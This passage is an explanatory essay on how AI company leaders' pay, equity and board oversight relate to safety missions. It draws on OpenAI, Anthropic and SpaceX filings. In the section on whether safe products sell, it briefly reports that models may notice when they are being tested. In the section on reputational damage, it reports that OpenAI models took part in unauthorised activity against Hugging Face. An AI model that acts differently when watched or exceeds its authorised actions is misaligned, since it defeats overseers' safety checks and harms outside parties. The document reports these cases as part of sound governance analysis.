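# Pay, Accountability and the Safety Mission: How to Bind the Leaders of AI Research Organisations

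## AI companies with a mission, and the people who run them

A handful of companies build frontier AI, the industry's name for the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. Two of the most prominent, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), present themselves as more than businesses. Each has a public purpose, or mission, written into its founding documents, which is roughly that advanced AI should be safe and benefit humanity. Their leaders, meaning the chief executives, founders and senior managers who decide what to build, test and release, also have to raise money, win customers and keep up with rivals. Anyone can follow commercial progress through revenue, share prices and model releases, but progress on the mission is much harder to follow. This raises the question of whether such companies should be designed to tie leaders directly to the mission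 and, if so, whether to do it through their shares, their pay, their hold on the job or the threat of a penalty.

### The two missions

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission, as stated in OpenAI's *Our structure*, is to "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". OpenAI's Charter, an earlier statement of principles, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under the Charter, OpenAI would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others achieve the same goal. OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* states that the for-profit company that now does most of the AI development has the same mission as the nonprofit that controls it.

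Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before it sells shares to the public, gives the company's purpose as "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit ...". Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, found slightly different wording in the 2021 certificate of incorporation: "the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Anthropic's *Making AI systems you can rely on*, which lists the company's values, calls the mission "the final arbiter in our decisions".

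Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's mission statement contains a unit, a starting level or a threshold for judging whether the company succeeded in a given year. Two phrases in OpenAI's Charter come close. The definition of AGI refers to a share of economically valuable work, which an economist could try to estimate, but the estimate would show whether AGI had arrived, not whether anyone was better off. OpenAI also promises in the Charter to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that gets close to AGI first, and to help it instead, typically when that project has "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Somebody would have to guess that probability, and it concerns a rival's prospects. Anthropic's wording is slightly easier to apply because "responsible development" describes conduct, and an outside reviewer could form a view of a year's conduct. That view would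 still be a judgement rather than a measurement, and the "long-term benefit" part could not be assessed until much later.

The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) reports from Anthropic's 318-page filing that the company's revenue reached $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier, while its operating loss shrank from $2.1 billion to $693 million. In the filing, Anthropic uses the term "Company Purpose" 42 times and warns investors that it cannot assure them it will achieve that purpose.

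Both companies are public benefit corporations (a legal form explained below), so the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires each board to report to stockholders at least every two years, with supporting facts, on how well the company has promoted its stated benefit. But the board chooses both the objectives and the standards for judging progress. It doesn't have to publish the report or use an outside standard unless the company's own rules require it. Experts quoted in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, an Associated Press story, saw wide leeway for Anthropic to decide how to measure its benefit to society. One of them, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, doubted that people immersed in Silicon Valley would even ask the right questions about measurement. A vague purpose does have some advantages, since nobody writing a charter in 2015 could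 have picked a measure of AI's benefits that would still make sense today.

### Principals, agents and humanity

A woman who is about to move abroad hires a builder to repair her roof. She wants the repair to last, while he wants to be paid and to start his next job early, and he knows far more than she does about what is under the tiles. Economists call her the principal and him the agent. The principal–agent problem is the difficulty of getting him to do what she would want when she cannot watch him and their aims differ. She can specify the materials in a contract, or hold back a third of the price until the first heavy rain. If the work is bad enough, she can dismiss him and hire someone else, or sue. None of these remedies works perfectly, and all of them require her to be involved in some way, such as by signing the contract or checking the ceiling for leaks.

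Company law has its own versions of these remedies, with the shareholders as principal. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the standard arrangement, in which shareholders elect the directors and can remove or sue them, and the directors choose and oversee the chief executive. Directors often receive part of their pay in shares, so they gain when shareholders gain. In start-ups the link is closer, because investors usually sit on the board. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes how such boards hire and fire senior managers and approve their pay and stock options.

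Humanity lacks most of the controls that shareholders have over managers. It cannot write the manager's contract. Anthropic itself points out that customers, workers and suppliers can bargain over terms, but the general public has no contract with the company, so it cannot charge the company for harm. (Economists call costs and benefits that fall on outsiders externalities.) Humanity cannot dismiss the manager either, because it has no vote at the stockholders' meeting. It also cannot sue, because under the Delaware Code the directors of a public benefit corporation owe no duty to the people the benefit is meant for. Only stockholders can bring a case over how the directors balance stockholders' interests against the public's, and they need at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Even then, the directors win if they informed themselves, had no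 conflict of interest and reached a decision that some sensible person could approve.

An AI company's work is also harder to inspect than a roofer's. A bad roof leaks within a winter, but the worst consequences of an AI model might appear years after its release, or only once. And while the woman with the roof knows she wants it dry, people disagree about what would benefit humanity.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, takes its title from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who predicted that companies would shed their social commitments over time. In their account, boards fear that a less scrupulous bidder will promise higher profits and buy the company, and they wrongly believe that the law obliges them to maximise the share price. *Amoral Drift* adds that at AI companies the pressure comes less from traditional shareholders than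 from scarce employees and large technology partners who have a claim on future profits.

Anthropic is less worried about everyday business. It argues that public benefit and commercial success mostly go together, because safety research needs frontier models and frontier models need revenue. On this view, the two conflict only in rare, extreme decisions, such as whether to finish checking a model for catastrophic risks or to reach the market first. That may well be right, but it doesn't make the problem much smaller, because those rare decisions are the reason to have a mission.

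OpenAI and Anthropic have each appointed a body to stand in for the absent principal. In its *November update*, the campaign Not For Private Gain interprets the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation as having the power to hire and fire the for-profit company's directors. The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, who have no financial interest in the company, elect some of its directors.

### What leaders earn, and in what form

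A share is a part of the ownership of a company, and equity covers both shares and rights to receive or buy them. An option is a right to buy a share later at an agreed price, so it gains value only if the share price rises above the agreed price. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, which draws on the company's filing, reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, received 992,500 options in June 2025 to buy shares at $2.38 each. At the year-end share price of $17.66, they showed a paper gain of about $15 million.

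Amodei received 1,717,000 restricted stock units in the same month. Each unit is a promise of a share, which the holder receives after meeting certain conditions. Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, got 14 million options on joining in 2024. A quarter of them vested (became the holder's own) after one year, and the rest vest monthly over the following three years.

A bonus is a payment on top of salary, usually for hitting the year's targets. A compensation committee is the group of directors who set senior managers' pay and any targets tied to it.

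Salary made up less than 4% of Amodei's $17.96 million package for 2025, and stock units and options made up about three quarters. Financial Express reports two conditions on the stock units: time must pass, and the registration statement for the company's stock-market listing must take effect. Private companies often attach the second kind of condition, and it shows that a board can make a leader's shares depend on an event. In principle, that event could just as easily be a safety review.

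A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects and a public benefit named in its charter. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, used Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter to explain to Boston 25 News how this differs from an ordinary company. Musk offered so much more than Twitter seemed to be worth that its directors would have breached their duty by refusing, even if they had thought him the wrong person to run a public forum. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed that concern. The balancing is mandatory on paper, but Anthropic has called it "legal latitude", which seems more realistic given how few people can enforce it. There is also little experience to draw on, because the public benefit corporations already on the stock market, such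 as the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are far smaller than either AI company.

### Three senses of "tied to the mission"

Suppose a company releases a model, and eighteen months later it emerges that the model helped criminals shut down a hospital network. What does it mean to say that the chief executive's position tied her to the mission?

It could mean that the company tied part of her pay to its results on some measure of safety, in which case the failure should have reduced her pay. For that to happen, the compensation committee had to choose, before the release, a measure that this failure would affect. If the committee counted safety tests completed before launch, she may have received the full amount.

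It could mean that the board had the power to remove her for failing the mission. Directors can do this without a formula if they have lost confidence in her and can enforce their decision. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, citing a lack of candour with it, which no one had quantified. Fan and Nguyen recount that nearly 670 of about 700 employees then threatened to leave, and that Altman was back within five days.

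Or it could mean that she would have to hand back pay from earlier years, or be fined by a court or regulator, if she harmed the mission. Such a penalty is decided after the damage, so nobody has to define success in advance. But someone has to show that the damage happened and that she caused it, which may be difficult when hundreds of people worked on the model and criminals misused it.

Mission-linked pay, dismissal and penalties can bind the same leader to different degrees. Someone with a large shareholding and secure control of the votes can lose a fortune and still keep the job. A salaried manager with no shares has little to lose except the job. Of the three, only mission-linked pay gives a leader anything extra for a good year. Dismissal and penalties threaten loss, and a leader who faces only loss has some reason to hide bad news as well as to be careful.

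### Five answers and where they part

Proposals for binding leaders, or for deliberately not binding them through money, come down to five:

- Give leaders ordinary shares, on the reasoning that a company that causes a disaster or forfeits public trust wrecks its own value, and its leaders' wealth with it.
- Pay them by mission results, so that a good year for safety is worth something to them even when it was a poor year for sales.
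- Leave them little or no financial stake, so that a decision to delay or cancel a model costs them nothing personally.
- Rely on a board, or trustees behind the board, with the power to remove them.
- Hold back much of their pay for years, take it back if harm comes to light, and make them personally liable for serious failures.

Some of these arrangements are easy to combine. Anthropic, for example, already has both leaders who own shares and a trust that elects directors. Others are incompatible, most obviously giving a leader ordinary shares and giving them no stake at all. A company that pays its leaders for mission results also has to decide how large those payments must be to matter compared with a founder's equity.

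Much of the disagreement comes down to four questions. One is whether rewarding one part of safety would draw effort away from the rest. A builder paid per tile lays tiles quickly and neglects the gutters, and a chief executive with a bonus for one part of safety might similarly neglect the others. If so, paying for a partial measure could be worse than not paying for safety results at all. A closely related question is whether anyone can measure success at AI safety well enough to pay for it, since a year without a disaster looks much the same whether care or luck produced it. This matters most for pay tied to mission results and less for a board, which can act on judgement, although directors need some evidence too.

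Companies in other industries have tied managers' pay to safety and social goals. What those managers then did is better evidence than intuition, to the extent that those industries resemble AI.

Finally, pay may matter little compared with leaders' motives and pressure from rivals. In the Boston 25 News story, Kreps wondered whether Anthropic and OpenAI would rethink some of their guardrails as they face more competition, including from open-source Chinese models with fewer restrictions. A leader who believes a more careless company will win if hers slows down may release a model whatever her contract says. One who cares enough about the mission may hold it back whatever the effect on her pay. If most leaders are like one or the other, the choice among the five answers matters less than supporters of those answers think.

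## The case for giving leaders ordinary shares

Most companies already pay their leaders partly in shares, and some investors and founders think a company with a mission should do the same. They argue that a leader who owns part of a company loses money when the company is harmed, so she has a reason to protect it that a salaried manager lacks. Her shares also give her less reason to put energy into other ventures, and anyone who knows how many she owns can see what she stands to gain. Customers prefer AI models that behave well, the argument continues, so the value of her shares depends partly on how safe the company's models are. If all this is right, the company can reward her for safety through its share price and doesn't need to invent a separate measure.

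### Skin in the game

In September 2024 OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $150 billion, and Altman held no direct equity in it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) reports in *Sam Altman denies reports he will get a gargantuan equity stake* that Altman and Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, told staff this concerned investors. In *Why investors want startup founders to own equity*, Goldman, Hays and Kopytoff (2024) cite a person familiar with the situation who said investors were "pushing hard" for him to take a stake. News reports mentioned a 7% stake, then worth about $10.5 billion. Altman denied any plan for a giant stake. Bret Taylor, who chairs the board, confirmed only that directors had discussed whether equity for Altman would benefit "the company and our mission".

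The investors were asking for something ordinary. Andy Harrison, who runs the venture capital firm S32, told Goldman and colleagues that a chief executive without an aligned interest would typically worry him. By "aligned", investors mean that the leader gets richer when they do. A pay consultant, Jody Thelander, put the median holding at around 6.5% for male founders whose companies had raised more than $90 million. The safety argument for shares also assumes that whatever wrecks the public's interests wrecks the company. If so, a leader with 7% of a $150 billion company who approves a ruinous model loses $10.5 billion, while one with only a salary loses the job, the salary and a good deal of reputation.

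Tracy Barba, an ethicist at Santa Clara University, objected in the same article that investors and company leaders may start putting financial returns ahead of the long-term effects of AI. Her point is compatible with the investors', because the same 7% would have given Altman a strong reason both to avoid ruining OpenAI and to approve anything likely to raise its value.

Altman has come round to the investors' view, though for a different reason. *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second* (Dina, 2026) summarises an interview in which he called his lack of equity "trust-destroying" and said he wished he had just taken the stock. He explained that most people do not think about the world that way. This implies that people start looking for a hidden motive when someone runs one of the world's most valuable companies for almost nothing. A shareholding gives them a motive they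 can see and measure. Asked whether he did the job for power, Altman said that "would be closer to true", but outsiders cannot check that motive in a company filing. According to NDTV Profit's *$30 Billion Mistake?*, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and president, told an audience in November 2026 that he had urged Altman to take equity when they were setting up the company's structure, and Altman replied that he should have listened.

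Brockman's finances are a useful test of the claim that shares reduce the pull of outside ventures. He testified in May 2026 that his OpenAI stake was worth almost $30 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI co-founder discloses $38 billion stake, financial ties to Altman* (the headline figure is in Singapore dollars). He also owned shares in Cerebras, an AI chip maker, at times when OpenAI was discussing whether to buy it. The Indian Express' *$30B stake, Sam Altman ties* reports that he had advocated an acquisition or merger and that, when a lawyer asked about a conflict of interest, he said he had disclosed the investment to colleagues.

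Brockman's very large stake did not stop him from having outside interests, but it may have reduced their influence on him. At the $825 billion valuation The Indian Express reported for March 2026, he owned roughly 3.6% of OpenAI. A bad chip deal that cost the company $1 billion would therefore have cost him about $36 million, and he would have come out ahead only if his Cerebras shares gained more than that, whereas an executive with Cerebras shares but no OpenAI equity would have profited from any gain. This is a real advantage of share ownership, but it protects the company's money rather than the public.

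### Whether safe products sell

Shares serve the mission only if the share price responds to safety. Dario Amodei has long maintained that it does. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) relates that he told Fortune businesses want models they can easily control and understand, qualities he thinks are also needed to avoid disaster. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* quotes an early copy of Anthropic's share-sale filing, which lists among the company's strengths a culture in which capability and safety are "mutually reinforcing".

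A bank that lets a model handle customers' accounts needs it to follow instructions and keep secrets. Research that makes a model more obedient to the bank probably also makes it less likely to defy its developer. Failures also cost developers money. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes Anthropic telling investors that it might discover a model's unexpected abilities only after release and then have to withdraw or retrain it "at significant expense".

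But other statements in the same document fit the theory less well. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026), which draws on a draft of the filing, reports that Anthropic expects the market to reward reliable and secure AI but describes the returns on its safety spending as unclear. Anthropic was much more definite that new models drive revenue, and that it has to release them in a "continuous and overlapping cadence" to stay at the frontier. In one sample week in July 2026, about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research went to safety work. Nobody knows the right share, and the figure leaves out staff, whom safety research also needs. Still, the share would probably be higher if customers paid for safety as readily as for capability.

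Anthropic also warned investors that its public purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities at a cost to near-term shareholder value, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes. The warning would be unnecessary if safety and profit always coincided. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the warnings are too mild and that Anthropic played down its willingness to bear real costs for safety to sound like a normal company. That may be an unkind reading of a document that lawyers wrote for investors, but if it is right, Anthropic's management expects shareholders to dislike spending on safety.

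A further difficulty is that customers and investors can only pay for the safety they can see. Amodei has built Anthropic's brand around safety, and some people in Silicon Valley accuse him of exaggerating AI's risks to help the business, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*. He answers that his concerns are genuine and that outsiders can already verify some of what he says. Even if he is entirely sincere, Anthropic may not know how safe its models are. Wang and Soni quote its admission that the models may notice when someone is testing them, which it calls "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". Investors would then have little chance of knowing, and the share price would mostly reflect visible things like embarrassing incidents and the company's reputation.

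### What Anthropic's leaders own

Anthropic filed its registration statement publicly on 26 October 2026 and amended it on 2 November. Its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November, as The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports. The offer price of $83 valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, including shares it might have to issue under options and similar rights.

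Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, received $16.41 million for 2025, against his $17.96 million. According to Financial Express, both packages included $654,167 in salary, $9.26 million in stock units and $4.03 million in options. The gap came mostly from security costs, which were $2.75 million for him and $1.29 million for her. Anthropic says it pays its leaders mostly in equity to keep them and to align their incentives with "long-term shareholder value", as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic CEO's $18 Million Pay Was Mostly Stock And Options* puts it.

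That phrase can be compared with Anthropic's explanation of why it created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, in which it conceded that becoming a public benefit corporation does not "align [directors'] incentives with the interests of the general public". Anthropic's two top leaders are directors or answer to directors, and it chose to align their pay with the interests of shareholders. Presumably it expects the trust to protect the public's interests.

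The vesting terms follow the same pattern. The stock units granted in 2026 carry the same two conditions as those granted in 2025. The second, which NDTV Profit calls the performance condition, is that the registration statement takes effect. The company had met that condition once trading began, so the leaders now need only stay in their jobs. Anthropic's policy for taking back pay applies when it restates its accounts. The company also forbids executives to hedge their shares by buying financial protection against a fall in the price. Anyone who wants leaders to share the financial risk should welcome this ban, since a leader who could insure her holding would no longer have much at risk.

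The annual awards have grown very quickly. In February 2026 each Amodei received 2,374,010 stock units and 1,431,490 options with an exercise price of $17.66, and in July each received another 537,430 stock units. At the offer price of $83, each Amodei's awards are worth about $335 million, although much of that has yet to vest.

Even so, the awards matter far less than the founders' existing holdings. Dario Amodei owns about 240.6 million shares, according to Mint's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut*. Some reports give 245.3 million, which includes 4.6 million shares that he can vote but does not own. According to the figures Financial Express lists from the amended filing, the other six founders' totals, which include some options and stock units, are all within about 2% of his. His holding was worth just under $20 billion at the offer price and nearly $27 billion at the first trade of $111.50,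 though he has pledged 80% of it to philanthropy.

A move of seven and a half cents in the share price changes the value of Dario Amodei's holding by as much as his whole pay package for 2025. Courtney Yu of Equilar, which collects data on executive pay, says in Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei made $18 million in 2025* that founders who run companies typically own so much equity that they can live off it and take little in annual pay. If a board wanted to offer Amodei a bonus for safety, the bonus would have to be large enough to matter beside changes of that size in the value of his shares.

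The Tech Portal reports that the founders' share sales are restricted for up to 365 days, and The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) adds that they may sell a portion after the company reports its first-quarter results. A year is a long restriction for a stock-market listing, but a dangerous capability might take much longer to cause its worst harm.

On the day of the listing, Amodei said that Anthropic aimed to improve the AI industry whether or not it was ahead of its rivals (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). But the value of his shares depends on whether Anthropic is winning. The difficulty is sharper for OpenAI, which promised in its Charter to give way to a safety-conscious rival that gets close to AGI first. Keeping that promise might completely fulfil OpenAI's mission while wiping out most of the value of its equity. Shares reward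 leaders for their own company's success, which neither Anthropic's purpose nor OpenAI's mission requires.

### Harm beyond the company's value

The main objection to relying on shares is that a share price cannot fall below zero. When a company fails, its shareholders lose what their shares were worth, but they are not normally liable for more. If the company does more harm to outsiders than its total value, shareholders therefore do not bear the excess.

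Imagine a company worth $1 trillion that is deciding whether to release a model. There is a 99% chance that the release goes well and adds $200 billion to the company's value. There is a 1% chance that it ends in a disaster, which destroys the company and does $50 trillion of harm to everyone else. (All amounts in the table are in billions of dollars.)

| | Chance | Owners | Everyone else | Together |
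|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release goes well | 99% | +200 | 0 | +200 |
| Disaster | 1% | −1,000 | −50,000 | −51,000 |
| Expected result | | +188 | −500 | −312 |

The expected result is the sum of each outcome multiplied by its probability. For the owners, that is 0.99 × 200 − 0.01 × 1,000, or a gain of $188 billion. Everyone else has an expected loss of $500 billion, so the expected loss for the world as a whole is $312 billion. A leader with 1% of the shares would expect to gain $1.88 billion by approving the release, so her shares give her an incentive to approve it.

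The owners would refuse only if the chance of disaster were above one in six, but society as a whole should refuse once it passes about 0.4%. Between those two figures, a leader guided by the value of her shares would go ahead when she should refuse, and giving her more shares would strengthen her incentive to do so.

The table's figures are invented, and the assumption that outsiders gain nothing from a successful release favours the objection. A good model might help to cure diseases or make workers more productive, and the developer's profits would not include much of that benefit. If a successful release were worth more than about $315 billion to people outside the company, releasing the model would be a good bet for the world. A leader with shares could therefore sometimes be too cautious from society's point of view, because she ignores benefits to others as well as harm to them. This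 is a fair correction, but the share price is still an unreliable guide to the public interest, because it leaves out both the largest benefits and the largest harms.

The 1% is harder to assess. Wang and Soni report that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the probability that AI could kill humans within the next decade above 10%. That estimate concerns AI as a whole rather than a single release, but it suggests that a small chance of enormous harm is a realistic concern. In the most extreme case, the shares have no deterrent effect at all. Discussing whether to buy Anthropic's stock or lend it money, thezvi remarked that if AI kills everyone, "the stock and the bond perform identically". The leader would die too, which gives her a strong reason for care, but she would have that reason without owning shares. The shares only add a reward if the release goes well.

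Some shareholders do bear part of the outside harm. A pension fund that owns a slice of every listed company would take some of the $50 trillion loss through its other holdings, and it might well vote against the release. A founder with nearly all her wealth in one company would not, and the case for skin in the game depends on that concentration of wealth.

### Options and the appetite for risk

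Options make this problem worse, because their holder can gain as much from success as a shareholder without sharing the loss. She won't buy the shares if their market price ends up below the price set in the option.

Suppose the leader of the same company instead has options to buy 1% of its shares for $10 billion, their price today. If the release succeeds, the shares are worth $12 billion and she makes $2 billion. If the company collapses, she lets the options lapse and loses nothing. With a 1% chance of disaster, her expected gain is $1.98 billion, only slightly more than the $1.88 billion for someone who owns 1% outright. At a 20% chance of disaster, the shareholder expects to lose $400 million and refuses. The option holder still expects to gain $1.6 billion, so she goes ahead with a release that would be bad even for the company's own shareholders.

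A real option holder would be somewhat more careful than this. Options that would make no profit today are still worth something because the shares may rise in the coming years, and ruin would end that prospect.

The problem is also mild for Anthropic's leaders at the moment, because their options let them buy shares far below the offer price of $83. The Amodeis can buy at $2.38 under their 2025 options and at $17.66 under those from February 2026, so the share price would have to fall by 97% before the 2025 options became worthless, and by 79% before the later ones did. Until then, the options lose a dollar with every dollar off the share price, just as shares do. Anthropic does not grant options at a discount, so new options would have an exercise price at or above the current market price, where their holder has the least to lose from a fall. If a board has decided to give leaders equity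 and is worried about recklessness, shares are the safer form.

### Whether the harm comes back to the company

Defenders of ordinary shares reply that harm to outsiders also lowers the company's value, because victims sue and customers leave. If the company bears enough of the harm in this way, a leader with shares will take it into account without anyone having to design a bonus.

Lawsuits can make companies pay large sums. The Straits Times reports that Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns over children's safety, after years of resisting shareholders who had tried to raise the issue. Suppose that the $1 trillion company considers a smaller release, with a 90% chance of adding $20 billion to its value and a 10% chance of doing $300 billion of harm to others. If courts made the company pay for none of that harm, its owners would expect to gain $18 billion.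 If it had to pay for all of the harm, they would expect to lose $12 billion and would refuse the release. They would break even if the company had to pay for 60% of the harm. Strong liability law therefore does make shares work better for harm of this size.

It cannot do the same for the $50 trillion disaster. In the table, the company already loses everything, so a court would have nothing further to take. To deter the owners from a release with a 1% chance of disaster, the disaster would have to cost them more than $19.8 trillion, about twenty times the company's value.

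Insurance is the usual way around such a limit. An insurer that would have to pay for the damage has good reason to inspect the company and charge more for careless work, so the owners pay for the risk of a disaster years in advance. But Anthropic told investors that no single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

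Reputational damage takes effect faster than court action, though it is less precisely targeted. In July 2026 OpenAI's models took part in unauthorised activity against Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*, Brockman said OpenAI then moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work. In November California's attorney general sued the company over the incident, and OpenAI disputes the allegations. Moving that many engineers is a substantial burden, which supports the defenders' case. But the victim and culprit were known, and the response came after the incident.

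The blame for a larger disaster might spread much further. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports Anthropic's warning that a serious incident involving any company's frontier AI could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation. A careful company's shares would then fall because of a rival's carelessness. The rival's shares would fall too, but its competitors would bear part of the cost, so its leaders would have had less reason to be careful.

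Customers probably exert the steadiest pressure, because they can leave within weeks and do not have to prove anything in court. They mostly care about harm to themselves. A software company will drop a model that deletes its files or invents facts, and a leader with shares will want to fix those faults quickly. But the company has much less reason to drop a model that writes excellent code and would also help a stranger design a pathogen.

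## The case for paying leaders by mission results

A model that would help someone design a pathogen may not lower its developer's share price until somebody uses it that way. A board that wants the chief executive to worry about the risk sooner can make part of her pay depend on how well the company prevents such harm. Boards write similar contracts for revenue and profit every year, so the main difficulty is choosing the terms.

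### Attention, commitment and the choice of growth

The most practical argument for tying leaders' pay to mission results is that it draws their attention to safety. Customers, investors and rivals all press the chief executive of an AI company for quick decisions, while safety work can usually wait another month without anyone noticing. Once some of her pay depends on a safety result, somebody has to collect the evidence, and the compensation committee has to discuss it at least once a year. Microsoft gave roughly this reason for adding a security category to its executives' bonuses in the fiscal year that ended in June 2025. According to its *Notice of Annual Shareholders Meeting and Proxy Statement 2025* (2025), the company did so to "emphasize the criticality" of senior leaders' work on cybersecurity.

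A published target also commits the board, which could otherwise find reasons to call almost any year a good one. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that when Anthropic listed its shares, Dario Amodei promised to pace the training and release of models, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe". He did not say how much confidence would be enough or who would judge it. Directors who tied his pay to that promise would have to settle both points in advance. After a bad year, they would have to withhold the money or explain to shareholders why they had paid it.

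But a target commits directors only if they cannot easily change it. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, bought the AI developer xAI in February 2026. SpaceX's amended registration statement, the *S-1/A*, shows that in 2024 the company gave Bret Johnsen, its chief financial officer, 4 million options that would vest as it generated cash above a set baseline. In January 2026 the board switched the measure to a form of operating profit that leaves out several costs. The board may have had good reasons for the switch, but a safety target that directors could replace halfway through would do little to bind them.

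The third argument is that a board also chooses a measure when it pays only for growth. A board that pays in ordinary shares, as Anthropic's does, has chosen the share price. Any measure of safety is incomplete, as critics of safety bonuses say, but so is revenue as a measure of whether AI benefits humanity, even though accountants can check it exactly. This argument is hard to rebut, but it doesn't prove that a poor safety measure is better than none, because a leader may neglect whatever the measure leaves out.

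### The terms of the contract

A board that ties pay to a result has to settle what it will measure, how much of the pay depends on it, what level earns the money, over what period, and who certifies the result. Microsoft, for example, settled all five for the revenue goal in the 2025 bonus of its chief executive, Satya Nadella. The goal carried about 35% of the weight and measured revenue with some adjustments for exchange rates and accounting. Microsoft set a threshold of $273.2 billion, a target of $290.6 billion and a maximum of $306.6 billion for the fiscal year. Revenue came to $289.2 billion, slightly below target, so this part of the bonus paid 95.81% of its target amount. The independent directors approved the payout.

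A leader's pay can be tied to safety effort or to safety results. A leader can control effort, such as the number of tests her staff run, and directors can check it within the year. But a company can run thousands of tests and still release a dangerous model. Results, such as serious incidents or weaknesses that outside testers find, are closer to what the public cares about, though they depend partly on luck.

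The weight a bonus gives to safety determines how much a leader loses by failing at it, and whether success elsewhere can make up for the loss. If safety carries a tenth of the weight, she can fail at it completely and still collect a large bonus for sales. To prevent this, a board can use a gate, a condition that cancels the whole payment if the company does not meet it. But directors may be slow to find that the company has failed if they know their chief executive would lose the whole payment as a result.

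Directors can base a revenue threshold on last year's figure. They have no similar baseline for the safety of a model far more capable than its predecessor, because last year's tests may be too easy for it. Zero is the natural target for serious incidents, but a company can also meet that target by not looking for them.

Annual bonuses suit revenue targets, but a company that paid a safety bonus every year would pay it long before a model's worst harm was likely to appear. Paying the bonus only after a decade avoids this problem, but a leader may care little about money that far away, or may have left by then.

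Finally, the certifier needs technical knowledge, access to unreleased models and no financial stake in the result. The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust roughly fit this description, because they have no financial interest in the company and Anthropic says they are meant to have expertise in fields that include AI safety.

### SpaceX's awards for Mars and space data centres

SpaceX's mission includes making human life multiplanetary, and in January 2026 its board tied an award of one billion restricted shares for Elon Musk to that aim. He holds the shares but cannot sell them until they vest. They vest in 15 equal parts, each tied to a higher company market value, from $500 billion for the first to $7.5 trillion for the last, in steps of $500 billion. Every part also requires a permanent human colony on Mars with at least one million inhabitants, and Musk must still work for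 SpaceX when the board certifies that the company has met both conditions.

The market-value conditions may be easier to meet than the colony condition. SpaceX's offer price of $135 in June valued the company at about $1.77 trillion, according to The Tech Portal, which puts it above the first three market-value steps. At that value, Musk would need only the colony to receive 200 million shares worth $27 billion.

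A separate award covers about 302 million restricted shares in 12 parts. These require market values from $1.065 trillion to $6.565 trillion, along with data centres off the Earth that can deliver "100 terawatts of compute per year". xAI had made an earlier award to Musk in 2025, which depended only on the company's value and had already earned him about 25 million shares. In March the board cancelled that award, including the shares he had earned, and replaced it with the new one, whose shares he may never earn.

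The Mars condition has strengths as contract design. It measures a result rather than effort, and nobody could fake a city of a million people. No rise in the share price can compensate for failing to meet it. The condition also shows that a board can be willing to make a fortune depend on something other than money.

The conditions in SpaceX's filing require a number of inhabitants, but they do not cover how many people die on the way or whether the survivors can come home. Neither award has a condition about the safety of AI, although SpaceX now develops xAI's Grok models. The data-centre award may even discourage caution, because Musk gets closer to earning it as SpaceX builds more computing power. SpaceX puts the combined capacity of its two Colossus data centres on Earth at about one gigawatt, and the award's target of 100 terawatts is a hundred thousand times as much. A terawatt already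 measures a rate, so the certifier would have to decide whether "per year" means that SpaceX must add that much capacity annually or run it for a year.

The SpaceX board, which Musk chairs, certifies whether he has met his targets. He held 85.1% of the votes before the listing, according to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX to Reward Musk for Mars Colony With 1 Million People* (2026), so the directors who would judge his results largely owe him their seats. Such dependence matters little for a Martian city, which outsiders could easily verify, but it would matter a great deal for a claim that an AI model is safe, because hardly anyone outside the company could check it.

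The awards may instead have been meant to give Musk control of SpaceX. Gerut (2026), in *Elon Musk bullet-proofed his $1 trillion ‘Mars-shot’ pay at SpaceX*, points out that there is no deadline and that SpaceX calls the milestones "improbable". The company may have an accounting reason for using that word, since US companies have to start recording the cost of such an award once they think success is probable. But Eric Hoffmann of Farient Advisors, a pay consultancy, told Gerut that Musk had a "0.00% chance" of reaching either goal and wanted complete control of the company. Musk can vote the shares before they vest, and they make up nearly a quarter of his shares with ten votes each. He keeps those votes whether or not anyone ever lives on Mars. A board that wanted to bind a leader to a mission would withhold the votes until the leader had earned the shares.

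### Microsoft's security bonus

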